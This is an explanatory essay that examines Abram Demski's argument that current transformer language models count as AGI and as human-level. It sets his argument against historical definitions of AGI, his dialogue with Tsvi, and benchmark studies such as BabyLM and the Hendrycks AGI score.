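# Abram Demski's claim that modern transformers already are AGI

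## What Demski claims and what "AGI" meant before language models

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that can handle many kinds of problems instead of one. Most people use it for something nobody has built yet, but Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks it already exists. He made the argument in "Modern Transformers are AGI, and Human-Level", a March 2024 post on LessWrong, a web forum where people argued about AI risk long before ChatGPT. Transformers are the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Demski claims that they are general enough to count as AGI and that they perform at a human level. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, since a system might handle every sort of task but do all of them worse than a child would.

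This account draws on Demski's other defenses of the same position rather than on the post. The main ones are a comment about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written exchange with Tsvi from 2025. Tsvi is a LessWrong writer who expects dangerous AI to take much longer than Demski does.

Demski has no model to sell. His field is agent foundations, the abstract study of what it takes for something to reason, hold goals and act in the world. MATS, in its profile *Abram Demski*, gives "Embedded Agency", co-written with Scott Garrabrant, as his best-known work, and describes his recent research as an attempt to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI. (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.)

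### Transformers, pre-training and narrow AI

Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. A transformer takes in a sequence, usually text, and predicts what comes next. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. The list for "bank" therefore comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The design isn't specific to any subject, so the same network can continue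 a proof, a recipe or a computer program.

The network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes all this, start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and after each guess adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The developer specifies no other task. Developers have since added further stages, two of which Demski discussed with Tsvi. With ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human judgements of better and worse answers. With the "reasoning models" of September 2024, it added training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out long attempts, and the developer trains it further on those that worked. Demski thinks each stage raised the limit on what models can achieve, because pre-training alone can at best reach whatever humans can produce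 a lot of data for. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. The model can still pick up a task from instructions or examples in the text a user supplies, which researchers call in-context learning, but this leaves the weights unchanged.

Narrow AI is a system that is good only at the task its makers built it for. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from Ray Kurzweil. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the examples of recognising zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam, and dates the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the early 2000s, when people wanted a contrast with systems like these. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes more impressive cases. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else without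 substantial reprogramming. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken so much re-engineering that the paper compares it to performing brain surgery on a person before every new sort of task.

*What is AGI?* (2013), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, considers a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow algorithms. It would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most others, which is also roughly true of individual people. MIRI still did not consider it generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary environments, or apply what it learned in one domain to another.

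### The early definitions

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) publicly launched the term "AGI" in their book *Artificial general intelligence*. They wrote that a body of research had so far gone without a name and that they would "christen" it AGI. Unlike ordinary AI research, it explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. In the preface, they conceded that "general intelligence" is not fully well defined and means different things to different researchers. They loosely described it as belonging to systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created.

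The opening chapter goes further. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, list five things an AGI should have if it is to roughly emulate human general intelligence:

- the ability to solve problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense that a human can
- most probably, particular efficiency in particular domains
- the ability to use its general and its specialised capabilities together
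- the ability to learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers
- the ability to get better at novel types of problem as it gains experience with them

They hedge much of this, and admit the list may be too closely modelled on people. They also say that human intelligence is "not all that general": people are quick at vision, language and social life, but must rely on slow tools such as mathematics for much else. So uneven abilities would not by themselves disqualify a machine. But they write without hedging that intelligence can only be achieved by a system capable of learning, "especially autonomous and incremental learning", in which the system builds on earlier experience to acquire more complex skills.

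The other early standard comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, who wrote about "human-level AI" rather than "AGI". In a 2005 article, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward passing. His sample of 22 jobs includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected colleagues to protest that this was far too hard, and replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

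Nilsson later softened his proposal, as MIRI notes, so that machines need only be able to automate the jobs, whether or not employers actually use them to do so. In the passage that Adams and colleagues adopted as their "pragmatic goal", he argues for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. Goertzel was one of the Adams article's twelve authors, so by 2012 the same research community was using both the term "AGI" and the employment test.

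MIRI considered four tests for AGI, of which Nilsson's employment test seemed the hardest. The others required a program to fool half the judges in a 30-minute Turing test with audio and video, a robot to walk into an unfamiliar American house and make coffee, and a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. MIRI leaned towards Nilsson's test but expected to choose a new definition within twenty years, because chess had once been considered the summit of intelligence and was then solved without AGI.

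### How a 2024 model measures up

The table sets a leading language model, as it stood when Demski wrote his post, against the main criteria.

| Criterion | Source | A leading model in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves complex problems in many domains | Pennachin and Goertzel | Met, for problems that fit into text |
| Takes on new tasks without reprogramming | Adams and colleagues | Met for a wide range; a written instruction is often enough |
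| Learns from teachers and surroundings | Pennachin and Goertzel | Partly met, within the supplied text |
| Improves at new types of problem through experience | Pennachin and Goertzel | Not met in any lasting way |
| Learns incrementally while in use | Adams and colleagues | Not met |
| Can learn any of the jobs people do for pay | Nilsson | Not met |

The model does well on breadth. Its breadth would have been astonishing in 2007, when some programs were good at chess or at checking theorems in particular logics but, according to Pennachin and Goertzel, none were good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. They had allowed that AGI might arrive through methods unrelated to any in their book.

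Language models fall short on learning. Demski agreed with Tsvi that a model's capacity to learn is "quite limited" once training is over. How much this counts against generality depends partly on whether in-context learning is the kind of learning meant in the early definitions, and partly on how well models cope with real novelty.

Language models also fail Nilsson's test because at least eight of his 22 sample jobs are manual, and a text model can't do manual work. Even without those jobs, a model would still fail, because the test compares it with the whole workforce, a standard no single person could meet either. MIRI admitted that this was a bit "unfair" but answered that an unusually able human might pass nearly all the vocational exams given a lifetime to train for each, while a real AGI could train itself much faster. On that reading, the test is meant to measure the ability to become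 competent at a job, and a model with fixed weights has only a limited form of that ability.

### What Demski means by "AGI"

Demski commented on GPT-4 under a LessWrong post by Nate Soares about AI and long-horizon tasks, such as big engineering projects. Somebody had cited the post as saying that language models are not intelligent, and Demski objected to that reading. He wrote that "GPT4 is AGI" and that saying otherwise would be moving the goalposts.

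Demski would leave the definition of "AGI" to the researchers who used the term to distance their work from narrow AI, and he says GPT-4 is "definitely not narrow AI". People worried about AI risk, he says, tend to equate AGI with AI that kills everyone unless it is aligned, meaning made to want the right things, but that is not what the letters stand for. He also makes what he calls an even stronger claim: GPT-4 does at least as well as a random human on most tasks that can be described and completed entirely in text. He says this makes it human-level AGI by "a very reasonable-seeming definition", if not by every possible one.

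Demski's appeal to the researchers who named the field only partly supports his claim. They wanted a contrast with narrow AI, and GPT-4 falls on the general side of it. But in the same book they also said they wanted systems that go on learning, and Demski drops that requirement. This is defensible because the term's own proponents called it poorly defined, but the history supports little more than calling his usage "reasonable by some early definitions." His second claim is further from the early sources. Nilsson measured machines against everything people do for a living, while Demski measures them against one randomly chosen person, on text tasks only.

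One commenter granted that Demski's reading of "AGI" was reasonable given what the words mean, but objected that it picks out the wrong thing. The commenter argued that humans are a big deal because they are capable of unbounded technological progress, including building superintelligence. Once AI can do the same, the commenter said, history will start to move at AI speed, and "AGI" would be a good name for that point. Demski agreed that the distinction was important but preferred the term "transformative AI" for what the commenter described.

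By 2025 Demski had settled on two terms, telling Tsvi that he would use "AGI" for "the merely-quite-general AI of today" and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for "the really dangerous thing that can do almost anything better than humans can". So when he says AGI is here, he is classifying existing systems, not claiming that they are safe or that the important part is over. He expects ASI to come later and to put biological life at risk.

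His forecasts make sense only on this usage, because otherwise they would predict something he thinks has already happened. Tsvi opens the dialogue by attributing to him a probability of about 50% for fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and later cites 60% for AGI by 2030, where "AGI" means roughly what Demski calls ASI. By the end, Demski puts an intelligence explosion before 2030 (AI research speeding itself up until it yields superintelligence) at "something like 30%", down from 50%. He says his views have depended a lot on whom he talked to last: superintelligence seemed decades away after talking with Tsvi, but less than ten years away after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario.

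He bases the 30% on two possibilities. One or two more big changes in training method could produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or scale alone could do so before the money runs out around 2028. If the only change by July 2030 were training runs about 568 times larger, he would put the chance of ASI at no more than 10%. If ASI has not arrived by 2030, he expects the chance per year to drop sharply, because investment cannot keep growing at the current rate and because the failure would be some evidence against the whole approach.

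Tsvi called the AGI/ASI terminology "very very stupid" because, he said, it assumed the answer to half of what they were arguing about, which was whether current systems are even remotely generally intelligent. He suggested "LP25", for the learning programs of 2025, as a neutral label. Demski accepted it for the rest of the discussion but stood by his reasons for using "AGI". He said that if every AI system ever built, including chess engines, X-ray classifiers and Uber's ride-sharing algorithms, were placed on a spectrum from narrow to general, there would be "an extremely large gap" between language models and the rest.

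That seems right, and it is a strong reason not to call these models narrow. It does not show where on the spectrum "general" begins. Demski suggested placing humans on the spectrum too, for comparison, but the gap he describes is between language models and other AI. Tsvi could accept all of this and still hold that the gap between language models and people is the one that matters.

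## Are transformers general?

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, including tasks nobody trained it for. Transformers can clearly handle a wide range of tasks, and most of the dispute is about how well they handle really new ones.

### How one model comes to handle many tasks

During pre-training, a language model only predicts the next token, but the text is so varied that good prediction takes many skills. Where a web page gives a sentence in French and then in English, a model that can translate will predict the English better than one that can't. Predicting the last line of a worked sum takes arithmetic, and predicting the last chapter of a detective story takes some idea of who had a motive. Training on all this text adjusts the same weights, so whatever the network learns from one kind of text is available when it processes another. After pre-training, a user can get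 the model to do a task by writing something whose natural continuation is the answer. After further training on human judgements, a plain request is enough.

In-context learning extends this to tasks that the training text never contained. Suppose a user enters ten film reviews, each followed by "plum" if it is favourable or "brick" if it is unfavourable, and then adds an eleventh review. To predict the next word, the model has to infer the rule from the examples. Attention lets it use the earlier reviews and their labels while it processes the new one. The model does not retain the rule in a new conversation.

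Researchers call this few-shot learning. In zero-shot learning, the user describes the task and gives no examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate zero-shot learning in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* with a prompt that asks for "equiantonyms" and defines them as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

### Breadth and depth

A 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes a similar case and predates Demski's post. They say the leading models are general in their topics, tasks, languages, the media they can process, and their "instructability", by which they mean in-context learning. They argue that a narrow system does only what its engineers envisioned, even if that includes several tasks, whereas a general one can do things its designers never thought of. They compare the models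 of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far faster and more reliable. So they don't think mistakes disqualify a model, and they say that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Marcus and Davis accused them of lowering the standard for AGI, and reported that Shane Legg, who helped coin the term, agreed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in language and that has measurable results. Marcus and Davis called this obviously false, saying that the models of the time could not reliably count, follow the rules of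 chess or avoid making things up, and were worse at five-digit multiplication than Marcus's nine-year-old child.

Marcus and Davis also argued that being useful for many things is not the same as general intelligence. Graphics chips were designed for video games and turned out to be good for training neural networks, but nobody calls them AGI. The comparison is weak because people had to build something new for each use of the chips, while a chatbot can take on a new task from a sentence of instructions. Their complaint about reliability is better, but it concerns how well the models do things rather than how many things they can do.

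*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) separates these two questions in a grid. The columns show breadth. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows show depth, measured against people. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

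| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
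| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be ASI |

Morris and colleagues therefore place the chatbots of 2023 in the general column, at its lowest AI level, "Emerging AGI". They thought the chatbots were "Competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. A system's overall level depends on its performance on most tasks, so a few good results do not raise it. They considered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's notion of AGI equivalent to level 1 ("Emerging"), and said that level 2 ("Competent") best fits most older notions of AGI.

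The grid gives Demski some support, since it puts ChatGPT in a cell labeled with the word "AGI". But the cell also presupposes some ability to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues call a prerequisite for generality. They don't say how a chatbot with fixed weights meets this requirement, though in-context learning is the obvious candidate.

Any such placement also depends on which tasks count. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this precise by defining generality as an average:

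$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

Here A is the system, B is its budget of computing power, time and data, Π is its score on a task τ, and μ is the distribution of tasks, meaning how often each kind comes up. A system that is general under one μ can fail to be general under another. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0.9 on familiar tasks and 0.2 on novel ones averages 0.83 if one task in ten is novel, but 0.55 if half of them are. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without a stated set of tasks is undefined rather than false. He adds that people are not general in any absolute sense either, because their abilities fit the surroundings and cultures they grew up in.

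Demski and Tsvi disagree largely about μ. Demski gives a lot of weight to the huge number of things people already know how to do. Tsvi thinks we should judge general intelligence by tasks where nobody has supplied the ideas.

### Copying ideas and originating them

Tsvi distinguishes copying an idea from being its origin, which he calls having it "originarily". The idea need not be new to the world, since somebody who independently reinvents a known theorem is still the origin of their own grasp of it. He thinks children do most of their learning this way, forming the concept of a chair largely by themselves and attaching the word "chair" to it afterwards. He says language models get the concept from human text. He also doubts that this text contains enough to learn real thinking from. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts and abandoned hunches, so a model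 never trains on the process of discovery.

Demski conceded much of this in 2025. He could discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model as if it were an interactive textbook, and he noticed no flaw in its explanations. But when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a somewhat novel way, it made basic mistakes. Its proofs of new theorems usually contained a step that assumed the conclusion, and newer models still made such errors in ways that were harder to spot. He agreed that models do poorly on creative tasks, and that a person with the same knowledge could do much that they can't.

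He did not think the weakness was fundamental. Developers train models to give users what they ask for, so a model that is stuck may produce something that looks like a proof when the correct response is that it has none. Better training could fix that. He also described current models as "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative", and cited a series of experiments on what models can infer from scattered data.

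In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, training the finished models further on a small, specialised set of texts. In one experiment, the texts gave only distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". The experiment used five hidden cities, including Paris and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example would reveal the answer. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 which city "City 50337" was, without showing it any of the distances. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick the local food from a list whose other entries came from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct dish a probability of 57%.

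Four other tasks had the same design. After training on inputs and outputs of simple functions, GPT-3.5 could often write out the function's definition, and it could run functions backwards though it was trained only on running them forwards. After training on single coin flips, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models favored the correct answer on whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples. GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than chance, at identifying a mixture of two functions that had no names.

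The models learned all of this through changes to their weights. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, and did not let it reason in writing, it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. The experiments are therefore evidence about what models can learn from data during training, but much weaker evidence about what a trained model can work out during a conversation.

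Tsvi was unimpressed for a different reason. He thought the experiments only showed a model attaching a new label to a concept it already had, which he considers the unimportant part of learning about chairs. Later work mostly supports him. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function experiments on Gemma 3, an open Google model, and looked at what the fine-tuning had changed. Often the change amounted to adding one fixed list of numbers, a "steering vector", to the model's internal activity. Training such a vector directly, without changing the weights, worked as well as fine-tuning or better. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the concept and that training pushes the model towards it.

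This is hardly surprising for Paris, but it is less obvious for x + 883, which GPT-3.5 also learned to name. A model is unlikely to have a ready-made concept of adding 883, though it certainly has concepts of addition and of the number. Wang and colleagues also found that the vectors were usually very different from the obvious candidate, which is the model's activity for the real concept minus its activity for the codename. Combining known concepts from indirect evidence is a modest kind of induction, not the invention of a concept, and it is roughly what Demski claimed.

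Demski has another argument that does not require invention. He imagines a model that can work out everything that follows from existing human knowledge, first by deduction and then by induction. Such a model would outdo every human expert on questions that call for expertise. He admitted that the models of 2025 were nowhere near this, and that their failures on category theory made him wonder whether similar models could get there.

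In 2026, models got much further with new mathematics than either man's examples suggest. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a function made of polynomials can be reversed by another such function. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

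These results make Demski's complaint that models can't prove new theorems out of date, which strengthens his case. They are awkward for Tsvi, because nobody had a disproof for the models to copy, and by his own definition whatever is novel is also originary. He could answer that a new object doesn't have to involve a new idea. As Demski himself pointed out, a calculator also produces something new when it multiplies two numbers nobody has multiplied before. But that answer is hard to accept for the Jacobian counterexample, given Tao's remark about brute force.

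Still, Tsvi had predicted that in the next few years models probably wouldn't, on their own, do insightful science or come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as the ones people invent. He had not included solving famous problems among the things they probably wouldn't do. The disproof and the counterexample settle questions that people had already posed, in terms that people had already defined, so they are some evidence against his prediction about science but not against the one about concepts. If originality is part of generality, the 2026 results are evidence that later systems have some of it, but they are little evidence about GPT-4 and the other models of March 2024.

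### How much data it takes

Tsvi's other complaint is that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing. Demski accepted that this is true of current models. He used to think this was because transformers cannot represent human concepts properly, and so have to memorise many cases where a person would use one generalisation. He changed his mind after reading about BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. By his summary, entrants reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from February 2019, with a human-scale amount of text. He thought a better-funded attempt might reach GPT-4's level.

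*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in 2023. Children encounter between two and seven million words a year, so the organisers limited the training text to 100 million words, with a smaller track of 10 million. A little over half of the text was speech, much of it film subtitles. The main test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Other tests covered language understanding and whether a model relies on grammatical rules rather than surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective rather than whether it contains the word "the".

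The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 0.74 overall. Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about 20,000 times as much text, scored 0.71. On BLiMP, ELC-BERT scored 0.85 and Llama 2 scored 0.84, both about three percentage points below people. On the test of rules against surface patterns, ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Without that test, Llama 2 would have had a slightly higher overall score than ELC-BERT.

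This result about grammar counts against the idea that transformers can't learn language from so little text. But it supports Demski less than he thought, partly because ELC-BERT went through its text more than 450 times, for a total of roughly 45 billion words. A child hearing seven million words a year would need over 6,000 years to hear that many. Warstadt and colleagues themselves say that this kind of training is not cognitively plausible.

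The bigger problem is that the small models lacked the ability to do tasks from a prompt, which is what makes large models general. When the organisers gave their own baseline models the understanding tasks through a prompt, with or without examples, the models often did no better than chance. The organisers therefore had entrants fine-tune their models separately for each task, whereas Llama 2 did the understanding tasks by in-context learning. ELC-BERT is also built to fill in missing words, not to write text. The findings compare it with Llama 2 and with RoBERTa, another fill-in model, but not with GPT-2. "GPT-2 levels of competence" is a fair rough description of ELC-BERT's grammar, but not of its abilities as a whole.

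Warstadt and colleagues expected human-level results within a few years, but later rounds have not closed the gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that models with realistic amounts of data still generally do worse than people on tests of syntax, and that making the text more like what children hear has mixed effects. Since the third round, the organisers have limited entrants to ten passes through the data, but Bazin and colleagues object that even this gives a model a much larger and more structured input than a child, who hears everything once. Imitating other parts of childhood has not helped much either. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no model that also learned from images beat the organisers' baselines, and none that learned by interacting with another model beat those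 that learned from text alone.

Tsvi also predicted that no model would match the leading ones of 2025 with 300 times less training data, and later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. BabyLM has far exceeded those ratios for grammar but has made very little progress on the other abilities of leading models.

### Learning new work

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, sets a different condition. For him, an AGI is one design whose copies can learn any job in the economy by themselves. Byrnes (2024), in *"Artificial General Intelligence": an extremely brief FAQ*, says that ChatGPT is "definitely not" AGI in this sense. Such an AGI could take seed capital and found a company as skilfully as the best human chief executive, or pilot an unfamiliar robot well after very little practice. Byrnes cares about where the competence comes from.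 A car company needs dozens of experts and years of work to make an AI that drives, but an ordinary person needs only some hours of practice, with the same brain design that people had 100,000 years ago.

This is close to the "autonomous and incremental learning" that Pennachin and Goertzel asked for in 2007, so it would be unfair to accuse Byrnes of inventing a requirement to exclude language models. The requirement also counts against models that perform well. If a model can do a job because its developer collected examples of that job and trained it on them, much of the general intelligence involved was the developer's.

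One commenter on Byrnes's piece thought the difference was only one of degree, and that language models with longer memories, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning would look a lot like a new intelligent species. Demski's view is similar. He had granted Tsvi that a trained model can learn little more, but he expected that context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, would keep growing, and that models would learn to develop new abstractions in their written reasoning while working on a problem. He gave the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, playing the video game *Pokémon*. Claude kept getting stuck in loops because it had to summarise its history to free up space, and so couldn't see that it was repeating itself, as it could with a longer context window.

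A longer context lets a model keep more information at hand, which may be enough for many jobs. But it is not continual learning, which researchers define as lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended. In the comments on the 2025 dialogue, one sceptic pointed out that Claude had failed at running a vending machine business and at *Pokémon*, where a child would have done better. Another commenter replied that Claude's performance was impressive given that it had no training for such tasks, and that developers would presumably soon add them to the training. That may well have been a good forecast, but the commenter was conceding Byrnes's point by relying on developers to do the learning that Byrnes wants the system to do.

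The mathematical results of 2026 do not change this. They show that a model can solve a very hard problem, but not that solving it made the model any better at the next one. A model that could carry such experience forward and use it to learn unfamiliar work would come much closer to meeting Byrnes's criterion. It might not satisfy Tsvi, who told Demski that even a language model in constant training would fail to do what people do when they quickly form a new concept or adapt an old one to a new situation.

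## Are transformers human-level?

A system is human-level if its performance falls within the human range. Testing this requires choosing which humans to compare it with, which tasks to set, and how to combine the results. In his claim about GPT-4, Demski compared it with a random human, considered only text tasks, and required it to match that person on most of them. Each choice is defensible but makes the standard easier to meet.

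### Which humans, which tasks, and how to add up

Whether a transformer is human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. A person drawn at random from the world's population might be a young child or unable to read. A typical adult is a higher standard, and a professional is a much higher one. A model that solves half the problems in a calculus exam does better than nearly all adults, but it would be a poor mathematics teacher.

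Whether transformers count as human-level depends partly on the tasks used to compare them with people. Exam questions are short, come with the information needed to answer them, and have answers that somebody can mark. A job includes many similar problems, but the worker also has to remember last month's decisions and figure out what needs doing next.

Combining the results is less obvious. Take an invented machine with ten abilities, which reaches 120% of the typical adult's score on nine of them and zero on the tenth. Its average is

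$$\frac{9 \times 120\% + 1 \times 0\%}{10} = 108\%$$

Whether that makes it human-level depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|
| The average must reach 100% | 108% | Yes |
| The same, but no ability can count for more than 100% | 90% | No |
| Most abilities must reach 100% | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Every ability must reach 100% | 9 of 10 | No |

The last rule seems absurdly strict if the missing ability is keeping time to music. But a machine that can't remember anything from before today could do very few jobs, and in that case the 108% is badly misleading. Demski's "most tasks" standard is the third rule, under which a complete failure in one area makes little difference.

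### Demski's school levels

Demski gave a more detailed comparison in his 2025 dialogue with Tsvi. He rated the writing of GPT-1 (June 2018) at roughly elementary-school level, GPT-2 (February 2019) at middle-school level and GPT-3 (June 2020) at high-school level. He considered GPT-4 (March 2023) roughly an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) roughly a graduate student, both "in all the majors at once".

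He added several caveats. GPT-4 scored very well on the maths SAT, an American university entrance exam, but still made elementary-school arithmetic mistakes. People did better than language models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. Models were also slower to acquire physical intuitions than their school level would suggest. His example was HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue, though he said modern models "basically ace" it.

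These are large exceptions, because they concern things that children can do. A graduate student who gets simple sums wrong would be very unusual, so we can infer much less from a model's school level than from a student's. The gap on puzzles has also reappeared in new forms. Harvey (2026) reports in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people scored 100% and the leading models scored under 1%. Harvey likens the test to working out a new app without instructions. These scores are from the launch, and models have often improved quickly on such tests.

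Demski originally used the school levels to forecast that models would soon overtake the best humans in every field if they kept improving at this pace. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi replied that it would not be a coincidence, because models learn mainly from data that humans produced. Demski agreed that this "invalidates Argument 1, at least as written", and now bases his forecasts on developers' record of finding new training methods. His concession doesn't affect the school-level comparison, because Tsvi was explaining why models might get stuck within the human range, which is roughly where Demski says they are.

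### Scoring models against a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure how far AI is from human level. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

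| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring a rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging a list; following a film | 2% | 4% |
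| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

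GPT-4's score of 27% is less damaging to the claim that it was human-level than it looks, because the test sets a much higher standard than Demski's. Most adults would also fall well short of 100%, since full marks require mastery of every area, which is more than a university degree guarantees. The sample questions include an integral from zero to infinity and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran.

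The test also covers sight and hearing, which Demski excluded. On the first four abilities, the ones closest to his text tasks, GPT-4 scored 18 out of 40 and GPT-5 scored 36. By this measure, something like Demski's claim fits GPT-5 much better than the model he made it about.

GPT-4's zero for reasoning is harder to explain away. One sample problem asks whether Mary, who picks up a sealed can of Pringles in a supermarket, is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. Nearly any adult could answer, yet GPT-4 got no points for problems about what other people know. The published scores are whole percentage points, so a zero may not mean complete failure, but it is still evidence against Demski's claim on the sort of task he had in mind.

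Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Users compensate by putting whole documents or codebases into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", where a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. They say it is expensive and stops working for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They admit that this makes the total score a poor guide to what a model can do. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory and still be seriously impaired by what amounts to amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the ten scores separately, and acknowledge that weighting them equally is only one reasonable choice.

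In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those scores are too old to establish how capable the models of late 2026 are.

### When a human test misleads

Simple programs can do well on some tests designed for people, which is a known problem with giving those tests to machines. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported on a program that scored above 100, the human average, on some standard IQ tests. It was an undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester, and it consisted of about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words.

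The program could only answer IQ test questions, and it worked because the tests reuse a few types of question. To continue a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked for an arithmetic progression, then tried other patterns such as squares and Fibonacci numbers. To find letters that completed several words, it searched a list of words. For types of question it could not handle, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the score expected from guessing.

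An IQ test is useful for people because their mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at number series is usually better than average at many things the test leaves out, so a small sample of questions is enough. A machine's abilities may not go together in this way. Vocabulary questions have the same problem. A person with a large vocabulary is probably good at inferring meanings from context, but a language model may have a large vocabulary only because it has seen nearly every word in print thousands of times.

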